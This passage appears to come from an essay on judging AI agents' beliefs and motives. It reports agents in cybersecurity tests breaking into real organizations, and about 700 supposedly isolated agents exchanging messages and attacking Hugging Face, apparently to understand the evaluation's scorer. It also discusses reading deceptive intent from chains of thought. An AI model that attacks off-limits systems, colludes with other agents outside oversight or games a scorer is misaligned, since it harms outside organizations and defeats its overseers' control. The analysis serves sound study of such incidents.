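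Smith and colleagues point out that when a model writes that it intends to mislead someone, its intention is usually clear, but the absence of such a statement doesn't show that it was honest. An interpreter can therefore give more weight to a confession in a chain of thought than to an innocent explanation, unless the confession is part of a story.

### Agents that attacked real organizations

In the summer of 2026, two AI companies disclosed that agents under test had broken into real computer systems. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that three of Anthropic's models had done this during misconfigured evaluations. In July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

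A false belief could explain what the agents did in the Anthropic case. In a cybersecurity test, an agent is told to attack something, and usually everything it can reach is part of the exercise. If a mistake in the set-up let the agent reach a real company, it might reasonably take that company for another part of the test. This would be an explicable error, like misjudging a boat in haze, and the agent could still reason well from it.

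Whether that explanation is right depends on what the agents would have done if they had known the truth. Investigators could restart copies of an agent from just before the attack, in a properly sealed environment, and add clear evidence that the target was real. If 45 of 50 copies then stopped, but only 3 of 50 stopped without the evidence, the false belief would explain most of the conduct. If nearly all of them carried on in both conditions, the agents might still have had a false belief, but it would not be why they attacked. Some copies might take the new evidence for part of the exercise, as Gemini seems to have taken the White House for fiction, so investigators would need to check that the evidence had changed what the agents believed.

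METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' attack on Hugging Face in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

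An agent with that motive must believe it is being evaluated, and these agents were being evaluated, so a mistake about that can't explain what they did. They may have been wrong about something narrower, such as whether Hugging Face was a permitted target. But an agent could also know that the company was real and off limits, and attack it anyway because it cared more about the score. Its beliefs would all be true and its reasoning sound, and the fault would lie in what it wanted. We can't tell from the motive alone which of these agents, if any, were like that.

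The messages are better evidence than a chain of thought in one respect, because other agents acted on them. If one agent tells another how to reach a system and the directions work, its statement must have fit the facts. But the 700 agents were not independent witnesses. If one of them wrote that the target was part of the test and the rest read it, they could all share a single mistake, like the readers of the island newspaper. About 500 agents did not join. Comparing what they had read with what those that joined had read would help show whether a particular message, true or false, made the difference.
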